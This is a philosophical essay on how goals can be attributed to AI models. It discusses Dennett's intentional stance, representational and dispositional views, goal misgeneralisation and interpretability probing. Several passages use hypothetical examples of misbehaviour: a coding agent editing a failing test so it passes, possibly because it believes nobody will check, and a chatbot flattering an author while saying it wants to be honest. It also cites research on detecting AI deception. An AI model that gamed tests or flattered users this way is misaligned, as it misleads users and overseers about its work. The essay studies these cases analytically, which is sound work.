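# Attributing goals to AI models: predictive stance, internal representation or disposition

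## What does it mean to say that an AI model has a goal?

In ordinary speech, something has a goal if it wants a particular outcome or is trying to bring it about. People now talk about AI models this way too. They say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, that a chatbot wants to please, or that a coding assistant is trying to get its tests to pass. Developers also try to change what a model wants. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) points out that some stages in the training of leading models are meant to shape the values the system will act on. Nobody can clearly answer whether such training has worked without first saying what it means for a model to have a goal.

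Philosophers have long argued over what it means for a person or an animal to have a goal, and their main answers also apply to AI models. The question is more confusing for AI models because machine learning researchers use the word "goal" for several quite different things.

### How training shapes what a model does

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them, and every connection carries a number, its weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the workings in *The Philosophy of Language Models*: each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that flow through the network in this way are its activations. They are temporary and differ with every input, whereas the weights store what the network has learnt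 and stay the same from one input to the next, a contrast that Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

Training means adjusting the weights in small steps, over millions or billions of examples, so that the network does better on some numerical measure. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The network gives a probability for each possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, typically on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers. Retraining means any further training intended to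 change the behaviour of an already trained model.

Once training stops, the network amounts to a rule, called the policy, that gives the probability of each action or output in each context. The context is everything the model receives before it acts, such as a robot's sensor readings or, for a chatbot, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any cues about its situation. Behaviour can therefore change either because retraining has changed the weights, and with them the policy, or because the same policy has been given a new context. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example of the second kind, in which GPT-3, a language model, often gives a better answer about Marie Curie's nationality if the user first supplies Einstein's and Gandhi's, even though its weights are unchanged.

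People speak of goals most naturally when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model acts without correct answers to copy, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. Brown and Young trained small agents this way in mazes of eight by eight squares, each containing an object such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of +1 and ended the episode, and every other move gave a reward of -0.1. An agent that arrived on its fifth move received a total of 0.6, and one that arrived on its tenth received only 0.1, so training favoured short routes. The agent's input was a picture of the maze, which did not include the reward. The training algorithm used the reward to adjust the weights, and after training the reward played no further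 part in what the agent did.

### Reward, task, outcome and stated wish

Machine-learning researchers often use "goal" to mean the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step from one state of the environment to the next. But its main example shows that a trained system can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. A mouse in a maze earns reward for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner in nearly every training maze. A mouse that has learnt only to go to the corner therefore loses very little reward in training. If the cheese is then moved, the mouse still runs competently to the corner.

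Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can allow it under a certain condition. Real training stops short of the best possible score. If mazes where the cheese is not in the corner make up a share of training no larger than that shortfall, a policy that always heads for the corner can still score well enough to be accepted.

People can make a similar mistake about language models, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They infer that because developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. But the measure used to train a system doesn't completely describe the system. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare saying that a language model's goal is to reduce its training loss, the error score that training drives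 down, to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Nobody expects animals to think about genetic fitness, and what we see them pursue is feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating.

A task given in a prompt is another kind of goal. A user who types "beat me at chess" gives a chatbot a goal in the way a manager gives one to an employee. The task is part of the context and disappears when the conversation ends. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine asking GPT-4 for poetry one day and for a game of chess the next; the instance that plays chess does not have the goal of writing poetry. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, holds that a goal of this kind need not be a desire. On his account, a system with desires has acquired a coherent set of goals through learning and uses them in practical reasoning, while most agents built on language models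 get their goals from their designers.

People who worry about a model's goals usually mean something more lasting, an outcome that the model steers towards in many different contexts, whether or not anyone asked for it. Researchers can look for such a goal by varying the context and checking what stays the same. Brown and Young put their trained agents into mazes with two objects, a situation that the agents' training had never included, and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Although training had not dictated what an agent should do there, the choices came close to a consistent ranking of the objects. The researchers used some of the pairs to estimate a single score for each object, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

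Goals are harder to attribute to chatbots, because a slight change in the wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two interpretations. Each conversation may produce a separate, short-lived agent with its own desires, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs.

A language model can also produce sentences about what it wants. The policy that produces "I want to be helpful" also produces recipes and sonnets, and if the user has told the model to play a pirate, it may well produce "I want gold" instead. With people, we check what they say they want against what they do. Smith and colleagues note that this check is hard to apply to a model that only converses, because there is no clear line between its acting and its talking. A model that also writes and runs code gives observers more behavior to check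 its statements against.

All four can differ in a single system. Suppose a chatbot's training rewarded high ratings from users, and an author asks it to criticise a manuscript. It might flatter the author, as it flatters people in other conversations, while saying that it wants to give honest criticism. The reward was for ratings, the task is criticism, the outcome the chatbot steers towards is a pleased author, and its stated wish is to be honest.

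### Beliefs and desires come in pairs

Even a lasting goal is hard to infer from behaviour, because goals produce behaviour only in combination with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that it will rain. They will take an umbrella only if they also believe that it keeps the water off and do not want to get wet. Different goals can also lead to the same act. One woman carries an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Her neighbour, who has not looked at the forecast, carries one because he expects to meet its owner and wants to return it. An onlooker cannot tell from the act alone which goal each of them has.

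For this reason many philosophers define belief and desire in terms of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire ties it to action. In its more refined version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, will go to the fridge if she thinks there is one inside and to the shop if she thinks there is not. She may also do neither, because she is asleep or wants something else more. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. Beliefs also differ from desires in that someone who believes there is a mango in the fridge when there is none has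 made a mistake, while someone who only wants one to be there has not.

Smith and colleagues call desires, beliefs and actions the intentional triad, and observe that knowing two of them often allows a fair guess at the third. People who study animals can usually assume what an animal desires and infer its beliefs from its actions. Researchers can't do the same with language models, because it is unclear which drives, if any, to attribute to a model, and what it seems to believe shifts easily with the context. They have only the model's actions to go on, and many combinations of belief and desire could explain those.

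### Three readings and one mouse

The claim that a model has a goal can be read in three ways. On the stance reading, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as a rational pursuer of that goal predicts its behaviour well. This reading comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On the representational reading, a system has a goal when an internal state represents an outcome and directs the system's actions towards it. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske have defended views of this kind about the mind in general. On the dispositional reading, a system has a goal when it is disposed to act in certain ways under certain conditions, whatever internal mechanism produces those actions. A statement about a goal is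 then shorthand for a long list of what the system would do in different circumstances.

Some people reject all three accounts. Millière and Buckner report a sceptical view that ascribing beliefs or desires to language models is a category error, and a milder view that it is a useful fiction.

A simple example shows how the readings differ. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, observes whether there is cheese to its left or right, and moves towards or away from it. Suppose the mouse is a robot controlled by a neural network, and it can locate cheese with or without light. It has been trained until it usually goes to the cheese. Its makers then retrain it to stay away, but they do all the retraining in lit rooms. Afterwards, the mouse avoids cheese in the light but still seeks it in the dark. Has its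 goal changed?

The makers changed the reward, and retraining changed the weights and the policy, since the mouse now does something in lit rooms that it did not do before. Switching off the lamp changes neither weights nor policy. The light is part of the context, and the same retrained policy produces avoidance with the lamp on and approach with it off. The mouse has no prompt and cannot talk, so there is no task or stated wish to consult. It is still unclear which outcome the mouse steers towards, because different combinations of goals and beliefs would produce the same behaviour. The mouse would avoid the cheese in every lit room if it now wanted to keep its distance from cheese whenever the light is on, but also if it wanted food as much as ever and believed that cheese in lit rooms was poisoned.

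Something similar to the mouse case has happened in an experiment. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents to reach one object and then trained them again to reach another. The agents kept some of their attraction to the first object's shape and colour, even when the second object did not share them. The mouse's makers penalise the old pursuit, whereas the agents' second round of training only rewarded a new one, but in both cases an earlier aim outlasted the training meant to replace it.

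Someone who adopts the stance reading asks which goal best predicts what the mouse does now, and whether the same goal best predicted what it did before. "Get the cheese" predicts the mouse's behavior in the dark but not in the light. "Get the cheese in the dark and avoid it in the light" predicts it in both, but is a more complicated goal.

On the representational reading, the question is about what happens inside the network. Suppose that before the retraining some pattern of activations represented reaching the cheese and drove the wheels towards it. Retraining may have removed the mechanism that produced this pattern, or left it intact and added another that blocks its effect in the light. The mouse might behave exactly the same in both cases.

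On the dispositional reading, no hidden fact of that sort determines the answer. The mouse has lost one disposition and kept another, and whether it still has the goal of getting cheese depends on how much of the old pattern must survive, and under which conditions. These include lit rooms and dark rooms, but also others such as dusk, a flickering lamp or a lit room with an unfamiliar kind of cheese.

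## When is a goal attribution a way of predicting?

On the stance reading, saying that the retrained mouse still wants cheese in the dark means that people can predict its movements there well by treating it as a rational cheese-seeker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea from 1971 onwards, and AI researchers who speak of taking "the intentional stance" towards a model got the phrase from him. He made two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that attributing goals helps people predict things, which hardly anyone disputes. The other, which is much more contentious, is that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a goal.

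### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines a chess player trying to predict a computer's next move. The player could in principle predict it from the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do this in practice. A player who had the program could instead take the design stance, working through the instructions by hand and assuming that every component works. People take the same stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the hour they set, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

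Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A human player's best hope of predicting a program's moves was to treat it much like a human opponent, assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules, can see the board and will make the best move available. This is called the intentional stance, from "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way a belief or desire is about something. The prediction also depends on what the player thinks the program knows. For example, its best move may be different if it has information about the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

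Ten years later, Dennett (1981) broke the procedure into steps in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The predictor credits it with the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, and with a false belief only when there is a special explanation, such as a lie or a hallucination. The predictor also credits it with basic desires for survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and with desires for the means to these. The predictor assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate as mistakes turn up.

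Dennett's 1971 paper describes a mouse that can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. If we assume that the mouse has true beliefs about where they are and wants both food and safety, we can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about mouse brains.

Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, and the stance narrows them to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. It may well predict that a politician will side with the unions against the party in a speech, but it will not predict the exact words.

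Dennett draws a more contentious claim from the strategy's success. He argues that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. On his view, it believes and wants whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

Treating a goal attribution as a way of predicting can seem to imply that goals are fictions, and Dennett gave readers some reason to think so. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage from his 1987 book that describes an emerging consensus among philosophers that beliefs and desires do not, strictly speaking, exist, but that talk of them is indispensable in practice.

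In *True Believers*, though, Dennett admits that his earlier presentation had invited a relativist reading, and he rejects it. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is an objective matter. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the objection that we might have no beliefs or desires from the point of view of Martians who could predict Wall Street atom by atom, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting anything. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still overlook a real pattern, if they didn't see that countless other movements, or another broker altogether, would have had the same effect on the market.

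He adds a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human hears a woman on the phone ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss to dinner and tell him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will deliver two people and a bottle within the hour. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the road, including a collision that the car narrowly avoids, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

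Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, then explained what makes a pattern real, using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if the shortest program that can produce it is about as long as the series itself. Data therefore contain a pattern when some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. Dennett's example is six grids of dots. A program printed the same stripes in all six, ten black dots and then ten white ones, but added a different amount of noise to each.

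Listing the colour of every dot in a striped grid of 900 takes 900 bits. A shorter message gives the rule for the stripes and then lists the dots that break it. If noise flips each dot with probability p, the list takes at least 900 × H(p) bits on average, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 73 bits with 1% of the dots flipped, 422 with 10% and 730 with 25%. At 50% it is the full 900, so the rule no longer shortens the message and no pattern remains. Image compression works in much the same way. The website Geometry Matters shows a test by Tyler Millhouse in which six increasingly noisy checkerboard images, each 65 KB before compression, shrank to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

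Dennett calls a pattern in data real when a shorter description of the data exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Attributing a desire is a way of compressing behaviour. "She wants 500 shares" is a short description that covers a huge variety of movements, with some errors.

The same trade-off applies to the retrained mouse. We could describe it with the short rule "it wants cheese" and a list of exceptions, or add a clause to the rule about avoiding cheese in the light. The list is shorter than the clause if the mouse meets a lit room once in a thousand trials, but longer if half its rooms are lit. So the best attribution depends partly on which contexts the predictor counts and how often they come up. Any formal version of the stance, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), also has to specify these.

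People often take Dennett for a behaviourist because his test for having a goal looks only at behaviour. The label fits the test fairly well, but not his view of what explains the behaviour. A behaviourist who followed B. F. Skinner would say that wanting ice cream is shorthand for a history in which eating it was rewarding, and for the resulting tendency to go and get some. Dennett objected that even if this were true, it would tell us very little about the machinery that regulates the tendency. A brain has a finite number of cells and yet copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, so he thought it must use some compact and extendable system of representation. He even thought that some version of the language-of-thought hypothesis, according to which the brain encodes beliefs in a sentence-like form, would turn out to be correct. But he insisted that this was a separate empirical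 claim. We already know that behaviour has the pattern, but research has to discover whether a matching pattern exists inside the head.

### What may the interpreter look at?

Other interpretationists disagree over how much evidence an interpreter may use. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts two answers from 1970s work on radical interpretation, the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language from scratch. Donald Davidson, who named the problem in 1973, allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter of a man called Karl knows all the facts about him as a physical system and has to "solve for the rest".

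Researchers studying AI models are in a position close to that of Lewis's interpreter. They can read every weight and activation, and rerun the network from the same state as often as they like. But they still need principles that connect these physical facts to beliefs and desires.

The two versions can support different goal attributions. Suppose two networks have exactly the same policy but compute it in different ways. Davidson's interpreter has no grounds for attributing different goals to them, while Lewis's might. To find out what the retrained mouse wants, Davidson's interpreter would test it in more rooms. Lewis's could also examine its internals to see whether the old cheese-seeking mechanism was still there, and would then have to decide how much weight to give that finding.

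### Thermostats, lookup tables and rival goals

A common complaint is that far too many things would count as having goals. We can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Dennett gives a harder case, the lectern he is speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move.

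We can easily exclude the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. We already knew it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into three criteria. An attribution explains behaviour well if its predictions are accurate, cover many circumstances that can be specified independently, and are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because nobody can say in advance when an apple will want to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" does better because it also suggests that she won't want another after several cups and may well want one tomorrow.

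The thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett accepts that it has beliefs, but he argues that there is very little to them. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is about heat only because someone has attached it to a boiler. As it gains eyes to spot shivering occupants, a knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, it becomes harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and its internal states come to be about heat in a more demanding sense. There is no point at which it acquires real beliefs. This account draws no sharp line between real goals and as-if goals, but it does allow us to say that one system's goals are much richer than another's.

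A more damaging objection is that a machine can produce the right behaviour by the wrong kind of process. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His best-known example is a machine that stores a table of every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed time, say an hour. At each turn it finds the conversation so far and prints the next stored line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers who filled in the table.

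Nobody could build Block's table, because there are too many possible conversations to store. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett's remarks about the brain suggest a partial defence. If no finite machine can be versatile without compact internal representations, then versatile behaviour is good evidence of the right kind of processing in every real case, though it doesn't guarantee it.

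Lederman and Mahowald discuss a simpler machine, the early chatbot ELIZA, which they describe as a lookup table. Someone who chatted with ELIZA for an hour might conclude that it has beliefs and desires, but they would be wrong, because the lookup explanation is more accurate and also predicts ELIZA's blunders. This reply does not apply to Block's machine, which makes no blunders. Its table predicts everything it does but is far too unwieldy to use, so the three criteria seem to favour attributing beliefs and desires to it. An interpretationist of Davidson's kind has to accept that result. An interpretationist of Lewis's kind can reject it, but only by treating the machine's inner process as relevant to whether it has beliefs and desires. Block's machine therefore does not undermine the stance as a method for predicting real systems, but it makes it harder to believe that predictability is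 all there is to having a goal.

Smith and colleagues update the example by imagining a language model's outputs stored in a giant table. Some of the stored answers might look like strategic deception to an outside observer, but a detector that examined the table's internals would find nothing those answers had in common.

Dennett accepts that two attributions could predict equally well, and says that there may then be no further fact about which is right. *Real Patterns* describes two observers who see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and who can both do well by relying on what they see. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says that they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believed it was on the bed, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface somewhere. Having to put a belief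 into precise words can hide this. Dennett's example of forced precision is a waiter who asks a diner how many baked beans they want.

Dennett thought that radical ties were negligible in practice for human beings, and cited a comparison by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short coded message may have two unrelated decipherings, but this becomes less likely as the message gets longer. Lewis, more confident still, held that if all the known constraints on interpretation allowed two perfect but different solutions, that would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, there are theorems about when behaviour leaves such ties.

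### Do invented names show that chatbots have intentions?

Lederman and Mahowald use a puzzle about names to apply interpretationism to language models. They start from a rival view, inspired by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, which they call bibliotechnism. According to this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's output must derive from the meaning of human text.

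The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because a causal chain connects it to someone who wrote about him. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, reports a similar argument by the philosopher Steffen Koch about the names in a model's answers. Lederman and Mahowald show that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning if the model takes its words from human text and reliably preserves whatever makes such text intelligible.

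But a name the model has just made up has no such history. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no training text uses it for him. In a second task, the model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. On a standard theory of names, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to something with it, so these cases raise the question of whose intention it was.

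Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might explain why a model's names refer to things. The first is the raters whose feedback shaped the model, but they expect that a model without such feedback could use names the same way. The second is the developers, but one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything. The user seems a better candidate, but the prompt could have come from a random generator. They find the reader most promising, but worry that a reader would also understand a sentence that wind had blown into sand, although it means nothing. A more careful version of the reader theory handles this case but has trouble with an imaginary frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and comes only on nights before rain.

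If the model has intentions, that would solve the puzzle, and interpretationists have independent reasons to think it does. Told that Lu is a professor of French history, a model will output that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining these answers by the model's weights and training data would be correct but too complex to use, while "it believes that Lu teaches French history" is easy to use and mostly accurate. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the invented names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. They stress that this conclusion has nothing to do with consciousness and does not imply much intelligence, since on many theories spiders and fish have such states too.

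The argument can also run in reverse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they think language models cannot plausibly have them and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing. Choosing between the two arguments requires deciding whether it is harder to believe that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody or that a chatbot intended something by the name.

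Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right, their result suggests only that a chatbot can have some aims. An intention to call Robespierre by a new name need not last longer than a paragraph, so it is no evidence of whether the chatbot has a lasting goal, or what that goal would be.

### What might a chatbot want?

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that people converse for reasons. For example, they ask a question because they want to know something and believe the other person may know it. He finds that treating language models as if they had such reasons gives considerable predictive power, yet it is hard to believe that a chatbot has all the desires behind human conversation.

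Goals are easier to attribute to some systems built around language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character from a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character acted in ways that would tend to bring the party about, given what it observed, and the software used the character's goals in determining whether the character should attend to something new. Such an agent suits the intentional stance very well, but its designers had written its goal in plain English, so an interpreter only had to work out its beliefs.

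We have no equally reliable statement of what an ordinary chatbot wants. Dennett's procedure requires us to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, and for animals we can roughly infer these from natural selection. *Intentional Systems* argues that because we work out beliefs from desires and desires from beliefs, our attributions would be unconstrained without the creature's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that evolution has designed it well. A chatbot has regularities in its behaviour, but no comparable needs. We also can't assume that it wants what its training rewarded, since the mouse that ran to the corner for cheese had learnt something other than what its reward was for.

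Suppose an interpretationist predicts a model's behavior by assuming "it wants to be helpful". This does well by Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, since it is easy to apply, covers an unlimited range of requests and is usually right. But "it wants to please the user" gives the same predictions in most conversations, and differs mainly when the truth is unwelcome, such as when a user asks for feedback on a weak manuscript they wrote. "It wants to say what a helpful assistant would say" is even harder to distinguish from "it wants to be helpful", and may differ only when a user assigns the model another role. The interpretationist has to look for contexts in which these attributions give different predictions, and may find that the most accurate one varies by context.

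Smith and colleagues explain why such tests are harder to interpret with models than with dogs. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learnt that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence for the simpler explanation. The test is informative because we are already fairly sure that the dog wants to play outside, so only its beliefs are in doubt.

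With a language model, the desires are in doubt too. A coding agent that edits a failing test so that it passes may want the user's program to work and believe that the test was wrong, or it may want a passing score and believe that nobody will look. We could tell it that someone will review the tests and see whether it stops. Stopping would fit the second explanation, but it would also fit the first, because the agent might have taken the remark as a sign that the tests were correct. Smith and colleagues, who call the attribution of beliefs and goals to language models "very underdetermined", point out that a change to the prompt may alter what a model believes, lead it to play a role, or give it a reason to mislead while its beliefs stay the same. These effects are hard to tell apart from the outside.

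Smith and colleagues use the intentional stance as their own working account of belief, and note that people constantly and successfully apply it to models. For example, a programmer decides that Google's Gemini wrongly believes the project uses a particular software tool, corrects the prompt and gets better code. The programmer set the task, so the goal is already known and only a belief needs correcting. When someone attributes a lasting goal to a model, the goal is not known in advance. Watching models act as well as converse may help, but Smith and colleagues warn that realistic settings also bring more alternative explanations.

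In McCarthy's comparison with codes, a longer message should have fewer possible decipherings, provided that one key fits all of it. Language models produce far more text than any person, but if what a model seems to believe and want varies with the prompt, its output may be more like many short messages, each with its own key. Lederman and Mahowald allow for some inconsistency, since people are inconsistent too, and say that attributions fail only when the inconsistency is deep and widespread enough. An interpretationist can therefore accept that a chatbot has goals in one kind of conversation while doubting that it has any single goal across all of them.

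## Is a goal a state inside the network?

On the representational reading, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers action towards it. Whether the retrained mouse still has its old goal when the lights are on therefore depends on whether the mechanism that once drove it to cheese is still there, and watching the mouse in more rooms would not show that. Anyone who claims to have found such a state has to show that it has content, that it affects what the system does, and that it works as a desire rather than a belief. Researchers have become fairly good at finding content and causal effects in neural networks, but have made much less progress in telling a desire from a belief.

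### A representation and its job

The modern version of this view owes most to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In 1980 he set out what he took to be the standard reasoning among cognitive psychologists: to think that Marvin is melancholy is to represent him as melancholy, which requires standing in some relation to a representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy.

Believing and wanting are then different relations to the same kind of representation. Philosophers often say that one representation sits in a "belief box" and another in a "desire box". The boxes are metaphorical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that "belief box" is a blanket term for whatever job belief representations turn out to do in the system, and "desire box" works the same way. Suppose that "Marvin is melancholy" is in Ann's belief box and in Ben's desire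 box. Ann may bring Marvin a cake. Ben may hide Marvin's letters, and if he finds Marvin laughing, he will try harder rather than conclude that he made a mistake.

A theory of this kind also has to explain why a pattern of activity represents one thing rather than another. Chalmers groups the main answers under two principles, information and use. According to the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, so neurons that fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view represent edges at that angle. According to the use principle, a state's effects determine what it represents, so a state represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Few philosophers now think either principle is enough by itself. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often doesn't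 settle which of several possible contents a state has.

Researchers have a method for each principle. To test for information, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations without seeing the network's input. To test for use, they change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. They may add a pattern that a probe has identified, or use activation patching, which means copying in activations recorded while the network was processing a different input.

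Both methods worked on Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could still identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They explain that this result proves little by itself, because the activations might have preserved just the list of moves, and the probe might have learnt the rules during its own training and computed the board from those moves. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that a probe would read a square as having a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that suited the altered board, which suggests that the model was using the representation.

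Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's outputs, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and have arisen through some process of selection. Othello-GPT provides evidence for the first three, although its skill seems to depend partly on a collection of rules of thumb. For structure, they cite a test in which GPT-3 worked out the numerical colour codes for blues after researchers showed it the codes for a few shades of red. Training, which keeps the weights that do well and changes those that don't, is a plausible form of selection.

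### Believed or wanted?

A model can be right or wrong about the squares of an Othello board, so the states that represent them look like beliefs. Goals are harder to find. Chalmers distinguishes a concept ("earthquake") from a proposition ("there will be an earthquake") and from an attitude to that proposition, such as expecting it or aiming at it.

If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition wouldn't show whether the network treats it as a fact or a goal. Suppose a lender's AI system represents the proposition that banks often refuse loans to some group of people. An auditor who found this representation would not yet know whether the system had picked up a fact about the market or was aiming at that result.

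Claims about what is "inside" a language model often go no further than concepts. In 2024 researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from millions. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic. But Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic. The sycophancy feature might therefore correspond to a concept, a goal or just a habit.

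Philosophers distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from standing or dispositional ones, which persist even when inactive. A person who is asleep, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, according to Chalmers, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and standing ones in the weights. If a coding agent is trying to get its tests to pass, the evidence should be in its activations while it works. If it has a lasting desire for approval, its weights must store that desire, because the activations are gone once the conversation ends. Probes usually read activations, so they may detect a goal while it is active. But finding nothing in a hundred conversations does not rule out a goal, because the conditions that activate it may not have occurred.

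Chalmers proposes a decades-long project to build a "thought log" that would record all of a system's important attitudes as they occur. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He thinks no broad and reliable method of this kind exists yet, and that probing does not obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

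Training a probe for a goal is hard because researchers lack reliable labels. To train a probe for "there is a black tile on e4", they need many positions labelled with the right answer, which they can get by looking at the board. To train one for "the model wants its user to be happy", they would need examples in which they already knew whether the model wanted this, which is what they were trying to find out. They could use the reward or the task as the label instead, but a system can steer towards something else, as the mouse did when it ran to the corner instead of to the cheese.

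### Criteria for beliefs and desires

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) collects the criteria that philosophers have proposed for counting a state as a belief or a desire. For beliefs, it uses four from a 2024 paper by Herrmann and Levinstein. A belief-like state should usually be true where we would expect the system to get things right (accuracy). It should also fit with the system's other belief-like states (coherence), work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and help produce the system's output (use).

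Researchers have looked for such states by training probes to separate true sentences from false ones. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Later researchers found a clearer separation in larger models, and could make a model treat a statement as true or false by editing its activations. Others have since argued that there are two relevant patterns, one that tracks truth and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Friedman and Duede report no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

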